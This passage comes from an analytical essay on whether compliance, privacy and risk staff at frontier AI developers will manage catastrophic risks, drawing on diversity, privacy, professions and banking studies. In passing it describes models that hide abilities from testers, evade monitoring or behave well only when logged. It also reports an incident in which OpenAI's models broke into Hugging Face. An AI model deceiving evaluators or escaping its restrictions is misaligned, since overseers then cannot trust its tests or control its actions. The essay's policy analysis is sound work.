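| Diversity training | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% |
| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0% → 16.8% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.2% |
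| Networking programmes | 19.3% → 20.6% | 1.4% → 1.4% | 2.0% → 1.8% |
| Mentoring programmes | 21.6% → 21.5% | 1.7% → 2.1% | 2.1% → 2.2% |

Committees and dedicated staff were the only measures followed by reliable gains for white women, black women and black men. Plans helped white women and, slightly, black men. Training was followed by a small fall in the share of black women and no reliable change for the other two groups. Yet 39% of the workplaces had training by 2002, compared with 19% that had a committee and 11% with full-time staff. Training, ratings, networking and mentoring each worked better for one group when the workplace had also made someone responsible.

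The gains were modest. A committee raised the share of black women in management by almost 30%, but only from 1.4% to 1.8%. The category "management" also includes everyone from the lowest manager to the chief executive, so the study cannot show whether anybody reached the top.

An employer might also have set up a committee because it already intended to promote more women. Kalev and colleagues checked for this by testing whether the mix of managers was already shifting two or three years before adoption, and by repeating the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted each measure. The results held. They could still be misleading if new chief executives created the committee and changed hiring in the same year at many workplaces.

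As a side result, they found that the measures worked no better among the earliest adopters than among later ones, whereas Westphal and Zajac found that early adopters of incentive plans were more likely than later ones to use them. A developer that wrote its first safety framework because SB 53 forced it to may therefore be no less able to make it work than a rival that wrote one voluntarily years ago.

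The closest equivalent at a frontier developer would be a named person or committee responsible for ensuring that the company carries out its framework. They would need authority and support as well as the title. When the study appeared, US federal rules required government contractors to give their affirmative action officer "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". Illinois's auditors will have to check whether the senior people responsible for catastrophic risk have much the same.

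### Whether it worked because managers can be counted

A developer cannot count the catastrophes it has prevented the way an employer can count its black managers. If assigning responsibility works only where somebody can check the result, the employment evidence has little bearing on catastrophic risk.

Kalev and colleagues cannot show whether making someone responsible for a result works when nobody measures it, because every workplace in their data had to file the federal workforce count. Affirmative action plans suggest that counting helped, since the officer reviewed the numbers every year, told managers which departments were behind, and set targets. But committees had the largest effects for women, and only some of them set explicit goals. They may have worked by making people from different departments share the problem, which an AI developer could copy without any numbers. The committees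 could still look up the numbers, however, so counting may have helped them too.

A developer can measure, for example, how many models it released before an outside test had finished, how long the testers had, and how many known security holes remain open after a month. Putting someone in charge would probably improve all of these, so this is a credible remedy for a company that adopts a policy and doesn't carry it out.

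It is a much weaker remedy for a test that would miss the danger. In the employment case, the measure was close to the goal, since the policy was largely meant to raise the share of women managers. Even there, critics suspected employers of relabelling ordinary jobs as management to improve their reports, and Kalev and colleagues had to check that their results held when they excluded workplaces with sudden jumps. Completing a test on time is much further from the goal of preventing a mass-casualty attack. A compliance officer who is judged on completed tests has a strong incentive to get them done, and little reason to ask for a harder test that takes longer and might fail.

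### Vague laws and powerful privacy officers

The optimists' second argument treats the law's vagueness as an advantage. It comes from Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, whose book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) compares how companies manage personal data in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. In an interview with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, they said they had conducted more than 100 interviews with chief privacy officers, engineers and others at the same companies, and regulators.

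Researchers found the most powerful privacy officers in Germany and the United States. This surprised them because Germany has a strict general data protection law and the United States has no general federal privacy law. The IAPP's *Corporate Privacy Practices Surprisingly Similar* (2013) quotes them as saying that the two countries "couldn't be more different in terms of their regulatory substance and form".

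Bamberger and Mulligan thought privacy rules in Germany and the United States were both somewhat ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the rules were more specific, companies tended to build processes for following them. German and American companies could not be sure of staying out of trouble by working through a list, so they needed someone who could judge what regulators and customers would object to next. That judgement was useful long before a product was finished, and privacy officers in these companies became involved in strategy, risk management and product design.

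SB 53 looks like an ambiguous law because it sets no thresholds of its own. If it prescribed a particular bioweapons test and a pass mark, a clerk could confirm compliance. Instead, somebody senior has to decide on a defensible threshold and might have to justify it to the Attorney General.

Edelman blamed the same kind of vagueness for hollow structures in employment law. Both sides therefore agree that a vague law leaves the company to interpret it, but optimists expect the company to hire an expert and listen, while pessimists expect it to choose the cheapest interpretation.

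Five countries are too few to show that ambiguous rules gave privacy officers their power. German law also gave data protection officers formal independence, and American companies feared lawsuits and embarrassing data breaches, so privacy officers in both countries had other sources of power. They also rose in companies where hardly anyone else claimed to understand privacy, whereas a frontier developer already employs safety researchers who know far more about dangerous models than its lawyers do. If executives need an expert's judgement on a threshold, they may go straight to those researchers. The law would then have strengthened the safety staff, which might be good for safety but would do little for the compliance function.

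### Why Waldman found weak privacy departments

Waldman studied the same profession and found privacy staff whom designers consulted late or never. The findings differ partly because the researchers looked at different companies. Bamberger and Mulligan started with privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. Mondaq's *Minding the Gap* describes research in which the pair interviewed the senior privacy officers of nine companies. A sample like that can show how much influence a privacy officer may gain, but it reveals little about the typical one. Waldman spent more of his time with the engineers and designers who were supposed to act on the privacy staff's advice, and he watched some of them at work.

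Bamberger and Mulligan also defined success differently from Waldman. They considered a privacy officer successful if the officer had the board's attention and a network of staff in the business units, while Waldman looked at whether the product collected less data. An officer can have that influence without reducing data collection, so the two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed engineers as well as executives, but those engineers worked at companies with unusually strong privacy officers.

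The choice of companies is probably enough to explain most of the difference between the two accounts, but timing may also have played a part. Waldman's book came out in 2021, three years after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect and required companies to keep many more records and complete more assessments. By Bamberger and Mulligan's reasoning, more detailed duties should push privacy officers towards form-filling. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for any of the difference.

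A head of compliance at an AI company who reports to the chief executive and briefs the board every quarter has achieved what Bamberger and Mulligan measured. Somebody would still have to ask the engineers whether this had ever changed a test or a launch date.

### Believers inside the organisation

A policy adopted for show can also gain supporters who later put it into practice. András Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, studied a government agency in a post-Communist country that had officially adopted a formal, rational budgeting method, while its established managers kept allocating money the old way. But the agency needed people who could operate the official method, if only to keep up appearances, and it recruited people who had trained in the method and believed in it. As their numbers grew and some reached senior posts, actual budgeting moved towards the official method.

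Something similar could happen at a developer that hires a few specialists to write its compliance framework. While summarising the test reports, they might notice that the outside laboratory had only four days to test the model, and begin to object. At first they could only complain, but five years later one of them may run the committee that approves releases.

Tilcsik studied a single agency, so his work shows that this can happen but not how often. The process also depends on the believers staying, and at least one of the AI ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed left. If frustrated staff resign faster than the company promotes them, they never become numerous or senior enough to change anything.

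An organisation's leaders can also impose recoupling, and it can be painful. Schools were among Meyer and Rowan's original examples of organisations that keep their formal rules separate from their daily work. For *The Myth Incarnate*, Tim Hallett (2010) spent two years observing an urban elementary school where "accountability" had been mostly a slogan and teachers had run their classrooms as they liked. When a new principal began to enforce accountability, teachers no longer knew what counted as good work or what to expect from one another. They called the result "turmoil", and many turned against the principal. The article examines how staff experienced the change and gives no evidence that pupils learned more.

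A frontier developer that started to enforce its framework strictly could face a comparable revolt, and its safety researchers might join it. A researcher who has spent years improvising new ways to catch a model misbehaving may not welcome a compliance officer who wants the same documented procedure for every release. Some would leave for a rival or a university, and people who know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities are even harder to replace than teachers.

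Managers can avoid the turmoil by conforming only when someone is watching. In some schools with compulsory teacher evaluations, principals have let teachers put on a special lesson for the evaluation and then go back to teaching as usual. An AI developer could likewise follow its policies only during an annual audit.

### How long the change takes

The principal's changes were still causing conflict during the two years Hallett observed. The shift Tilcsik described also took years, because it depended on hiring and promotion. Kalev and colleagues' estimates average over the whole time a measure is in place, so they don't show how fast change happens.

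Suppose a developer needs two years to turn its framework into something that governs releases, and it releases a major model every four months. It would release six models in that time, and the last might be far more capable than any it had in mind when it wrote the framework. If the two years began the day SB 53 took effect, they would end in January 2028, when Illinois's audit requirement begins.

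Delay also does more harm here than it did in employment. When an employer promotes few women for five years and then improves, the later gains are still worth having. But a company that starts following its policy properly in the third year cannot undo a mass-casualty event its model caused in the second.

AI companies might change faster than schools and government agencies. A company that doubles its staff in a year can change who works there much sooner than an agency that waits for people to retire, although most of the new hires will build products. A bad incident can also quickly bring about changes that years of persuasion could not. OpenAI asked California for stricter monitoring rules about a month after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Asking for a rule is easier than changing how a company trains its models, but it gives staff something to cite when they argue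 for that change.

Even so, two years looks too slow to rely on. The argument from internal believers gives reason to expect better compliance at the end of the decade, but much less reassurance about the models developers are training now. Assigning responsibility is more promising in the short run, since a chief executive can do it in an afternoon.

### Promises that the company has to live with

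The fourth mechanism concerns what companies say about themselves. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued that a gap between what companies say about corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what they do is not necessarily bad, because announcing an ideal that a company does not yet meet can help bring about improvement.

A public promise puts pressure on a company to keep it because other people hear it. A developer might announce that it will never release a model without independent testing before it has a contract with any laboratory. Its employees and journalists can then ask when the testing will start, and a manager who wants a budget for it can cite the chief executive's words. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald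 Publishing's summary. These professionals write such statements for a living, so they have a reason to want to believe that the statements matter.

Affirmative action provides some harder evidence. Kalev and colleagues describe a 1985 study in which the economist Jonathan Leonard examined 3,091 government contractors. He found that employers' hiring goals had positive effects on whom they hired, even though the goals were wildly optimistic and virtually no employer ever met them.

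The buyback and incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied are counterevidence. Companies announced them, their share prices rose, and many did little more. The outcomes may have differed because contractors had to review progress towards their goals every year and could face a government review, whereas shareholders seem to have been satisfied with the announcement.

Employees may also stop listening. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, describes managers who use fine words partly to persuade themselves. Staff are interested at first and look more closely at what the company does, but they disengage if managers keep repeating the same words and nothing changes. To avoid this, the article argues, managers need to move to a more "agonistic" style, in which people can openly contest the company's claims. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021),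 in *Talk-action Dynamics*, also distinguish between modes of aspirational talk, which makes sense because a vague hope is unlikely to have the same effect as a dated promise.

SB 53 complicates this mechanism. The contractors' goals could be wildly optimistic because missing one was not in itself an offence. Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for breaking a promise in its published framework, so ambitious promises are more likely to remain in speeches, blog posts and the company's own safety policy than in the framework.

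### Teaching compliance staff about catastrophic risk

Some people who work in AI compliance have made a practical version of the optimists' case on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe. They argue that the safety movement has neglected a large group of professionals who already attend the meetings where companies decide which AI systems to use. Many of them have never encountered the idea that a model could escape human control, but teaching them about it should be easier than getting safety researchers into the same meetings.

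A data protection lawyer on LessWrong described speaking at an IAPP event where the safety and compliance speakers seemed to be discussing different subjects. The safety speakers thought existing law left the most dangerous risks unaddressed, while the compliance speakers thought a company dealt with AI risk by classifying each use correctly. The audience liked the lawyer's talk on technical safety but struggled to follow it. The lawyer has since joined ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, to set up a seminar on frontier AI for legal professionals.

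In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, partly because the force's data protection impact assessment was inadequate and it had not done enough to check the software for bias. Most officers had probably regarded the assessment as a formality, but it helped decide whether they could lawfully use the technology. A compliance specialist reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that police forces became much more willing to have such systems vetted after the ruling.

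The main weakness of this argument is that most of these professionals work at companies that buy AI. They can stop a bank from using a chatbot, but they have no say in whether a frontier developer trains or releases the underlying model. They could still ask the developer for evidence before buying, and a developer might take such questions seriously if enough large customers asked them. But it is not obvious why customers would ask, because a bank that declines a model that might help somebody make a pathogen loses a useful product, and that person can still use the model. The forum specialist was also writing mainly about harm from AI in areas such as policing and healthcare, and explicitly set extinction risk aside.

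The argument is stronger for the small number of compliance staff at frontier developers. They summarise the risk assessments, help to decide which incidents the company must report, and could learn to recognise a weak test. It is unclear how much they would need to learn. The forum specialist had seen organisations bring in an AI expert for six months to set up their compliance systems. After the expert left, the remaining staff had trouble noticing when the AI behaved strangely. A short course would presumably leave its students with less expertise than those staff had.

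The employment evidence also counts against relying on a training course. Diversity training was among the least effective of the seven measures that Kalev and colleagues compared, and it worked better for white women where the employer had also put someone in charge of diversity. Teaching a lawyer how a model can deceive its testers is different from trying to change managers' attitudes, but a lawyer who learns to spot a bad test still needs the authority to demand a better one.

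## The case that compliance will take on some catastrophic risks and leave others

Compliance staff may handle some catastrophic risks well and neglect others. The theft of a model's weights resembles the data breaches that security and privacy staff have handled for decades, but few of them have dealt with a model that hides its abilities from testers. On this view, they will guard the weights competently but do little about deceptive models beyond documenting the risk. A developer's good record on preventing theft would then be poor evidence of how well it handles loss of control.

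### How an occupation comes to own a problem

The mixed view follows from a theory of how occupations compete for work. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott studied professions in nineteenth- and twentieth-century England, France and America. He argued that an occupation keeps a type of problem as its own work by diagnosing it, reasoning about it and treating it. For example, a doctor decides that a patient's chest pain is a heart attack, works out which treatment suits the patient, and gives it.

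Professions also have abstract knowledge, which lets them claim problems that used to belong to others. Jappe, Pithan and Heinze (2018), in *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*, recount Abbott's example of psychiatrists arguing that they understood criminal responsibility better than lawyers did. *Muscling in and Making Space*, an article on surgical care for older people, quotes Abbott's description of professions as "carnivorous competitors".

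An occupation presses its claim before three audiences, which Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, summarise as the workplace, public opinion and the law. Colleagues may let an occupation handle a problem long before any statute mentions it, and a statute may hand it a problem that colleagues never bring to it. Few occupations win a problem outright. Most contests end in one of five compromises, and each has a plausible version at a frontier developer:

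- One occupation directs another, as doctors direct nurses. Lawyers might direct the researchers whose test results they publish.
- Two occupations divide the work as equals, as architects and engineers do on a building. Security staff might take theft while safety staff take dangerous abilities.
- One occupation controls the knowledge and lets others do the work. Safety researchers might design a test that compliance staff administer.
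- One occupation only advises, as clergy interpret the meaning of an illness that a doctor has diagnosed. A compliance officer might comment on a release that researchers and executives decide.
- Different practitioners serve different clients. People from privacy might serve the companies that buy AI, and safety researchers the companies that build it.

Nurses' effort to win the right to prescribe medicines shows what decides between these outcomes. Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and found that seven countries had allowed nurses to prescribe by 2011, though doctors remained dominant in most. Nurses appeared to gain broader rights where the main motive was efficiency. By analogy, compliance staff should gain the most authority where executives want to save scarce safety researchers' time, which means over routine checks rather than hard judgements.

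Abbott's theory is better for identifying where professions compete than for predicting which will win. A later review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, notes that the theory has a great many variables and no formula for weighting them.

### Who has a claim on AI

Privacy professionals have made the most organised bid for AI governance work. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, IAPP argued that the world would soon need "hundreds of thousands" of AI governance professionals, and that people from privacy, security and compliance could retrain for the job. It called for a shared body of knowledge, recognised credentials, codes of conduct and laws requiring companies to designate qualified staff, based on how the privacy profession had grown under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. IAPP was pressing its claim before the public and lawmakers, much as Abbott described.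 But privacy officers usually diagnose improper use of personal data and treat it by having the company collect less data or protect it better, which is little help with a model that can explain how to culture a pathogen.

Lawyers can work out which duty applies and respond with advice, disclosure and careful wording. They are also licensed, and SB 53 gives them a text to interpret. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the framework the company publishes to satisfy the law. Auditors can apply their method wherever there are written criteria, though *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that large audit firms will need to work alongside specialists in alignment, bioweapons and cybersecurity.

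Security staff may be the best placed of all. They can test a company's systems, for example by hiring people to break in, and fix the weaknesses they find. They are also used to opponents who adapt. Their experience with human thieves could apply to the models themselves, since a model that tries to escape its restrictions is in some ways like a disloyal employee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, already lists running models in a sandbox with restricted outbound connections among its measures against insider threats.

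Safety staff understand dangerous models best, but their claim to authority over this work is weak outside the workplace. Nobody needs a licence to test a frontier model, and the researchers who do it disagree about how. Experts who disagree in this way can lose authority over their field. Jappe and colleagues studied how citations are used to measure scientific research, where scholars had proposed 169 new metrics since 1972. Organisations at the edge of the field contributed as many as those at its centre, and no group had the authority to decide which were valid. Companies that sell citation databases set the working standard instead, by choosing which metrics to distribute. If safety researchers cannot agree on a test for loss of control, the accepted test may be whichever one a developer or software vendor finds convenient.

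The most likely compromise is that safety staff write the tests and compliance staff check that they were run. British nurses work in a closely similar way when they supply named medicines to patients with a specified condition under a written protocol. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses draw up the protocol together, and the nurse then decides whether a patient fits it. This works well for predictable cases. When a model does something that no protocol covers, a compliance officer has to recognise that the case is unusual and call a researcher, and recognising it may be the hardest part.

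### What the credential and the management standard cover

A profession's training gives some idea of which problems it expects its members to handle. IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, the page describing its AIGP credential, says that a holder can "ensure safety and trust" in the development and deployment of AI. It lists subjects including how AI systems work, where people use them, what effects they have, the principles of responsible AI, and how current and emerging laws apply. IAPP added material to the exam for tests taken from 2 February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect.

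Those subjects could cover dangerous abilities and loss of control, but neither is named. A candidate could learn that SB 53 requires a developer to assess catastrophic risk without being able to tell whether a particular assessment was any good.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its text. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a hospital to a frontier developer. The organisation must write an AI policy, decide which risks it will accept, assess the risks, choose controls, audit itself and have senior management review the results. It may leave out any suggested control if it justifies the omission in writing.

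The standard covers familiar concerns in some detail, including fairness, privacy, transparency, security and the environment. Its guidance also lists election misinformation and deepfakes as issues for organisations to consider, and its list of security threats includes "model stealing". But its main requirements, list of controls and list of risk sources do not mention biological weapons, models that deceive their developers, or loss of control. The closest it comes is listing the level of automation as a source of risk and suggesting that developers consider "controllability".

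A frontier developer could still add loss of control to its list of risks, because the standard leaves that choice largely to the organisation. It would then need a way to assess the risk that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results" each time. A privacy team can come close to this with a well-designed questionnaire, but nobody can yet do it for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The standard does require organisations to monitor whether their controls work, but an auditor can check this only against the measure the organisation has chosen. OpenAI names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach, so this gap matters for frontier developers as well as for companies that buy AI.

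### What makes a risk easy to absorb

Abbott's theory, together with the record of privacy and employment compliance, suggests that a compliance function will absorb a risk most easily under five conditions:

1. The law names the risk. A compliance officer can then insist on discussing it, and the company has to write something down about it.
2. An accepted test exists. Without one, staff cannot diagnose the problem, and two competent people may look at the same model and disagree.
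3. Staff can administer a remedy. A privacy officer can have a file deleted, but cannot make a model honest.
4. An identifiable victim complains. Complaints bring cases for staff to learn from, and they embarrass executives who would rather not hear about the problem.
5. The remedy does not halt the main business. Executives will let a compliance officer add an approval step much sooner than they will let one cancel a model.

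These conditions are an inference. Abbott did not list them, and no study has tested them on AI companies. They also affect one another. For example, victims who complain often enough tend to get a law passed. The ratings in the table are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can see how the expected result would change.

| Risk | Law names it | Accepted test | Remedy staff can administer | Victim complains | Main business continues | Expected result |
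|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Already routine |
| Discrimination | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Largely routine |
| Theft of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the developer | Yes | Absorbed early |
| Cyber misuse | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly absorbed |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Partly | Partly | Only after an attack | Partly | Compliance keeps the records, safety staff make the judgements |
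| Manipulation | In the EU's code | No | Partly | Rarely | Partly | A policy with little behind it |
| Loss of control in internal testing | Yes | No | Hardly | Rarely | Partly | Incident reports and little else |
| AI that automates AI research | Indirectly | No | No | No | No | Left to safety staff |
| Racing between developers | No | No | No | No | No | Left to executives and governments |

Weight theft meets all five conditions, and it is the only catastrophic risk in the table where the developer is the obvious victim. OpenAI lists encryption, multi-party approval for access, detailed logs, penetration tests and an ISO 27001 certificate among its protections, and companies such as banks have long experience with such measures. They may still fail against a determined government, but compliance staff know how to judge whether they have been done well.

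Cyber misuse comes next. The victim of a hack usually finds out eventually and wants somebody to blame, and staff can suspend the account responsible. But defenders ask a model for many of the same things attackers do, so a strict rule drives away paying customers.

Biological misuse is harder for compliance staff because it produces no everyday cases. A privacy officer may handle dozens of complaints a year and learn from each, but an officer responsible for biological misuse hopes never to see a case and has to rely on safety staff to interpret test results. The officer can check that a filter on dangerous questions is switched on, but someone else has to judge whether it is good enough.

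People who have been manipulated often do not know it, so they seldom complain. It is also hard to show that a model, rather than a newspaper or a friend, changed someone's mind.

Loss of control during internal testing happens before the model has any customers. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was unusual because it had an outside victim who could object. If OpenAI's models had stayed on the company's own network, perhaps only its staff would have known. The available remedies are to restrict the model's access or stop using it, and both slow down the engineers who rely on it.

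Compliance is least suited to the last two risks, AI-accelerated research and racing. A developer that uses AI to speed up its own research is doing what its investors want, and the obvious remedy is to do less of it. SB 53 covers this practice mainly by requiring developers to report on risks from internal use. Racing happens between companies, so a compliance officer who can make one developer follow its own framework still cannot make a rival slow down.

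These gaps could matter a great deal. AI that accelerates its own development is close to the bottom of the table, but OpenAI has called it "potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade". OpenAI wrote this in a June 2026 proposal for federal law, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

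Safety staff may handle the neglected risks without help from compliance, but money and attention tend to follow legal duties. A developer might hire ten people to document the security of its weights because an auditor will ask about it, but hire nobody to check its models for deception because auditors don't yet know what to ask about that.

### How the predictions compare with OpenAI's risk tiers

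OpenAI's framework offers a partial check, because it covers several of these risks in one document. It grades a model's abilities in three areas.

| Area | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help comparable to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
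| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Offers little more than a search engine, or minor help to experts | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation and monitoring | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

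The framework also covers harmful manipulation but has no tiers for it. OpenAI calls this approach "exploratory" and expects to rely on monitoring after release instead of tests beforehand. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three areas but not for manipulation. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself, and warns that they "may evolve substantially". It attaches no such warning to the cyber and weapons tiers, and describes its cyber thresholds as measurable.

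Most of this fits the table. OpenAI treats the areas closest to existing security work as settled and those without an accepted test as provisional. Coverage of internal use is also limited. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight.

AI that improves itself does not fit the table, which puts it near the bottom even though OpenAI exempts it from the exploratory label. One explanation is that safety researchers had worked out that part for the company's own safety policy before any law required it. That would be consistent with Abbott, since it would leave the risk with safety staff, but it also means that a risk can reach a compliance framework without meeting most of the five conditions. The table is a better guide to which risks compliance staff will handle themselves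 than to which risks appear in the framework.

The match elsewhere is only modest support. OpenAI is one company, and it had already published the framework, so this was a consistency check and not a successful forecast. A simpler explanation is that scientists understand some risks better than others and OpenAI was candid about it. If researchers develop a good test for loss of control, the speed at which compliance staff adopt it would help distinguish the two explanations. They should adopt it quickly if only the science was missing, but if occupational fit matters too, they will be slow to use it as long as nobody complains and the remedy delays a release.

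The tier definitions suggest that a good test will be hard to develop. OpenAI places a model in the second loss-of-control tier partly because it can evade detection across many kinds of evaluation. A model with that ability could pass a test designed to find it, a problem that doesn't arise with theft because a stolen file does nothing to hide that it was taken.

According to Khan, the field lacks agreed ways to measure self-improvement and loss of control, and even the cyber and weapons abilities at the other end of the table. If she is right, OpenAI's settled tiers reflect the company's confidence more than any outside consensus, and "partly" may be a generous rating for the tests in those two rows. Compliance staff might take on these risks anyway, since a company can run a test routinely without outsiders agreeing that it works. This would produce the means-ends decoupling that the pessimists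 expect.

Khan also thought that, of everything in OpenAI's federal proposal, Congress could set up the publication of frameworks and transparency reports fastest, because templates already exist. The measurements that the reports are supposed to contain will take much longer. Under OpenAI's proposal, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would create these measurements with the developers it measures. Khan warned that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous, a power much like the one the database companies gained over citation metrics.

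### Laws that name loss of control

The best evidence against the mixed view is that lawmakers have already put the unfamiliar risks into law, without waiting for compliance staff to find them manageable. California, New York and Illinois all include a model's evasion of human control in their definitions of catastrophic risk, although no accepted test for it exists and hardly anyone has complained of being harmed by it.

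OpenAI's definition of loss of control closely follows the wording of SB 53 in including autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. California's definition does not cover manipulation, so OpenAI's framework probably includes it because the European code does. In both cases, OpenAI seems to have added a risk to its compliance document because of a legal duty, before anybody knew how to measure that risk. Legal recognition may therefore deserve more weight than the other four conditions.

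According to IAPP, the privacy profession grew rapidly once regulators required companies to name qualified people, and the supply of such people began to catch up only afterwards. A legal duty on loss of control could likewise create demand for tests, for specialists to run them, and eventually for courses that teach compliance staff to understand the results. Incidents would help by giving staff the cases they now lack.

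A company can also make up for a missing test with a cautious rule. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A compliance officer who cannot judge the model can still administer such a rule by asking for proof that the model falls below the threshold and insisting on the extra protections if nobody can supply it. Compliance staff can therefore influence a risk they do not fully understand. The rule would be burdensome for loss of control, however, because there may be no way to supply that proof for any advanced model, and executives would be tempted to accept weaker evidence.

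The laws have secured less so far. A developer must describe its approach to loss of control, but it can meet that duty with tiers it calls exploratory. It may also take years to settle which incidents developers must report. Khan points to a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident under that law. Cyberattacks were a familiar problem with an established profession working on them, so defining a reportable loss-of-control incident could easily take longer.

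Compliance staff may also treat loss of control as a familiar problem, as Clarke's planners did with unfamiliar disasters. A programme built from access permissions, activity logs and 72-hour notices might well catch a clumsy escape like the one in July 2026, but it would be much less likely to catch a model that behaved well whenever it was being logged.

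## Whether risk and safety departments prevented rare disasters in other industries

Banks, oil refineries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations employ people to prevent disasters that seldom happen but could ruin the company. Their record is a closer test of what AI compliance will do about catastrophic risk than that of diversity programmes or privacy reviews, which deal with frequent harms. Some risk and safety departments seem to have reduced losses, others made no measurable difference, and at some American banks the executives appointed to control risk may have increased it.

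### Chief risk officers before the 2008 crisis

A chief risk officer is responsible for the losses a whole bank could suffer, rather than those of one trading desk. After scandals around 2000 and the laws that followed, many large American banks promoted their risk experts to this post. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017) asked why banks then sharply increased their holdings of complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults.

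According to a summary from the University of Toronto, the three sociologists studied the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer used substantially more of the riskiest derivatives, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps. They did not use more futures and forwards, which are older and safer. Growth or more trading overall would probably have increased their use of both kinds.

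Pernell and her co-authors proposed two mechanisms. The first is a change in how risk managers saw their job. During the boom of the 1990s, banks worried less about failing, and risk managers lost influence. They regained it by presenting themselves as people who could raise profits for a given amount of risk. In a release carried by Newswise, Pernell said they came to regard a bank's financial cushion as a margin for error that did nothing for shareholders, and used derivatives to bring risk to the edge of the allowable limits. The second mechanism is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be careless afterwards. Once a bank had a senior executive for risk, other managers may have felt less need to police themselves.

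Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a more encouraging result. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the assets of the US banking system in 2007, and scored each one's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combined six facts, mostly from public filings:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
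- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average bank's.

They compared the scores with each bank's tail risk, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with stronger risk functions in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008. Over the whole period, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk the next year. That would reduce a typical bad-day fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

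This gain is useful but modest. The worst 5% of trading days come to about a dozen a year, so the measure captures how badly a bank does on ordinary bad days better than it captures the bank's chance of collapse.

### Whether the two bank studies conflict

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin looked at whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much influence the officer and the board committee had. Banks had a chief risk officer in about 81% of Ellul and Yerramilli's yearly observations, but the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about 21%. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer, so merely having one cannot explain much of the difference between the banks that did well in the crisis and those that did badly.

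The outcomes measured also differ. A bank can hold a large volume of risky derivatives and offset many of them against each other, so its holdings are an imperfect guide to its losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant link between the strength of a bank's risk function before the crisis and the volume of derivatives the bank traded during the crisis. In principle, chief risk officers could have encouraged the use of derivatives while strong risk departments limited the resulting losses.

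Rank alone cannot explain when risk officers help. Pernell describes banks moving their risk experts into top management and giving them much more power. If her account is right, those officers used their rank to promote the wrong thing. An officer's goals, and who judges the officer's performance, may matter more than rank.

There is less evidence on independence than Ellul and Yerramilli's description of their index suggests. They had data on the risk officer's pay, but not on whether the officer's bonus rose with trading profits or whether the officer could block a trade. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) measures independence more directly, by looking at reporting lines. In 2007 and 2008, bank shares did better where the chief risk officer reported to the board, and having a risk committee made no difference.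 Independence is plausibly part of the answer, but none of these studies tests it alongside the officer's goals.

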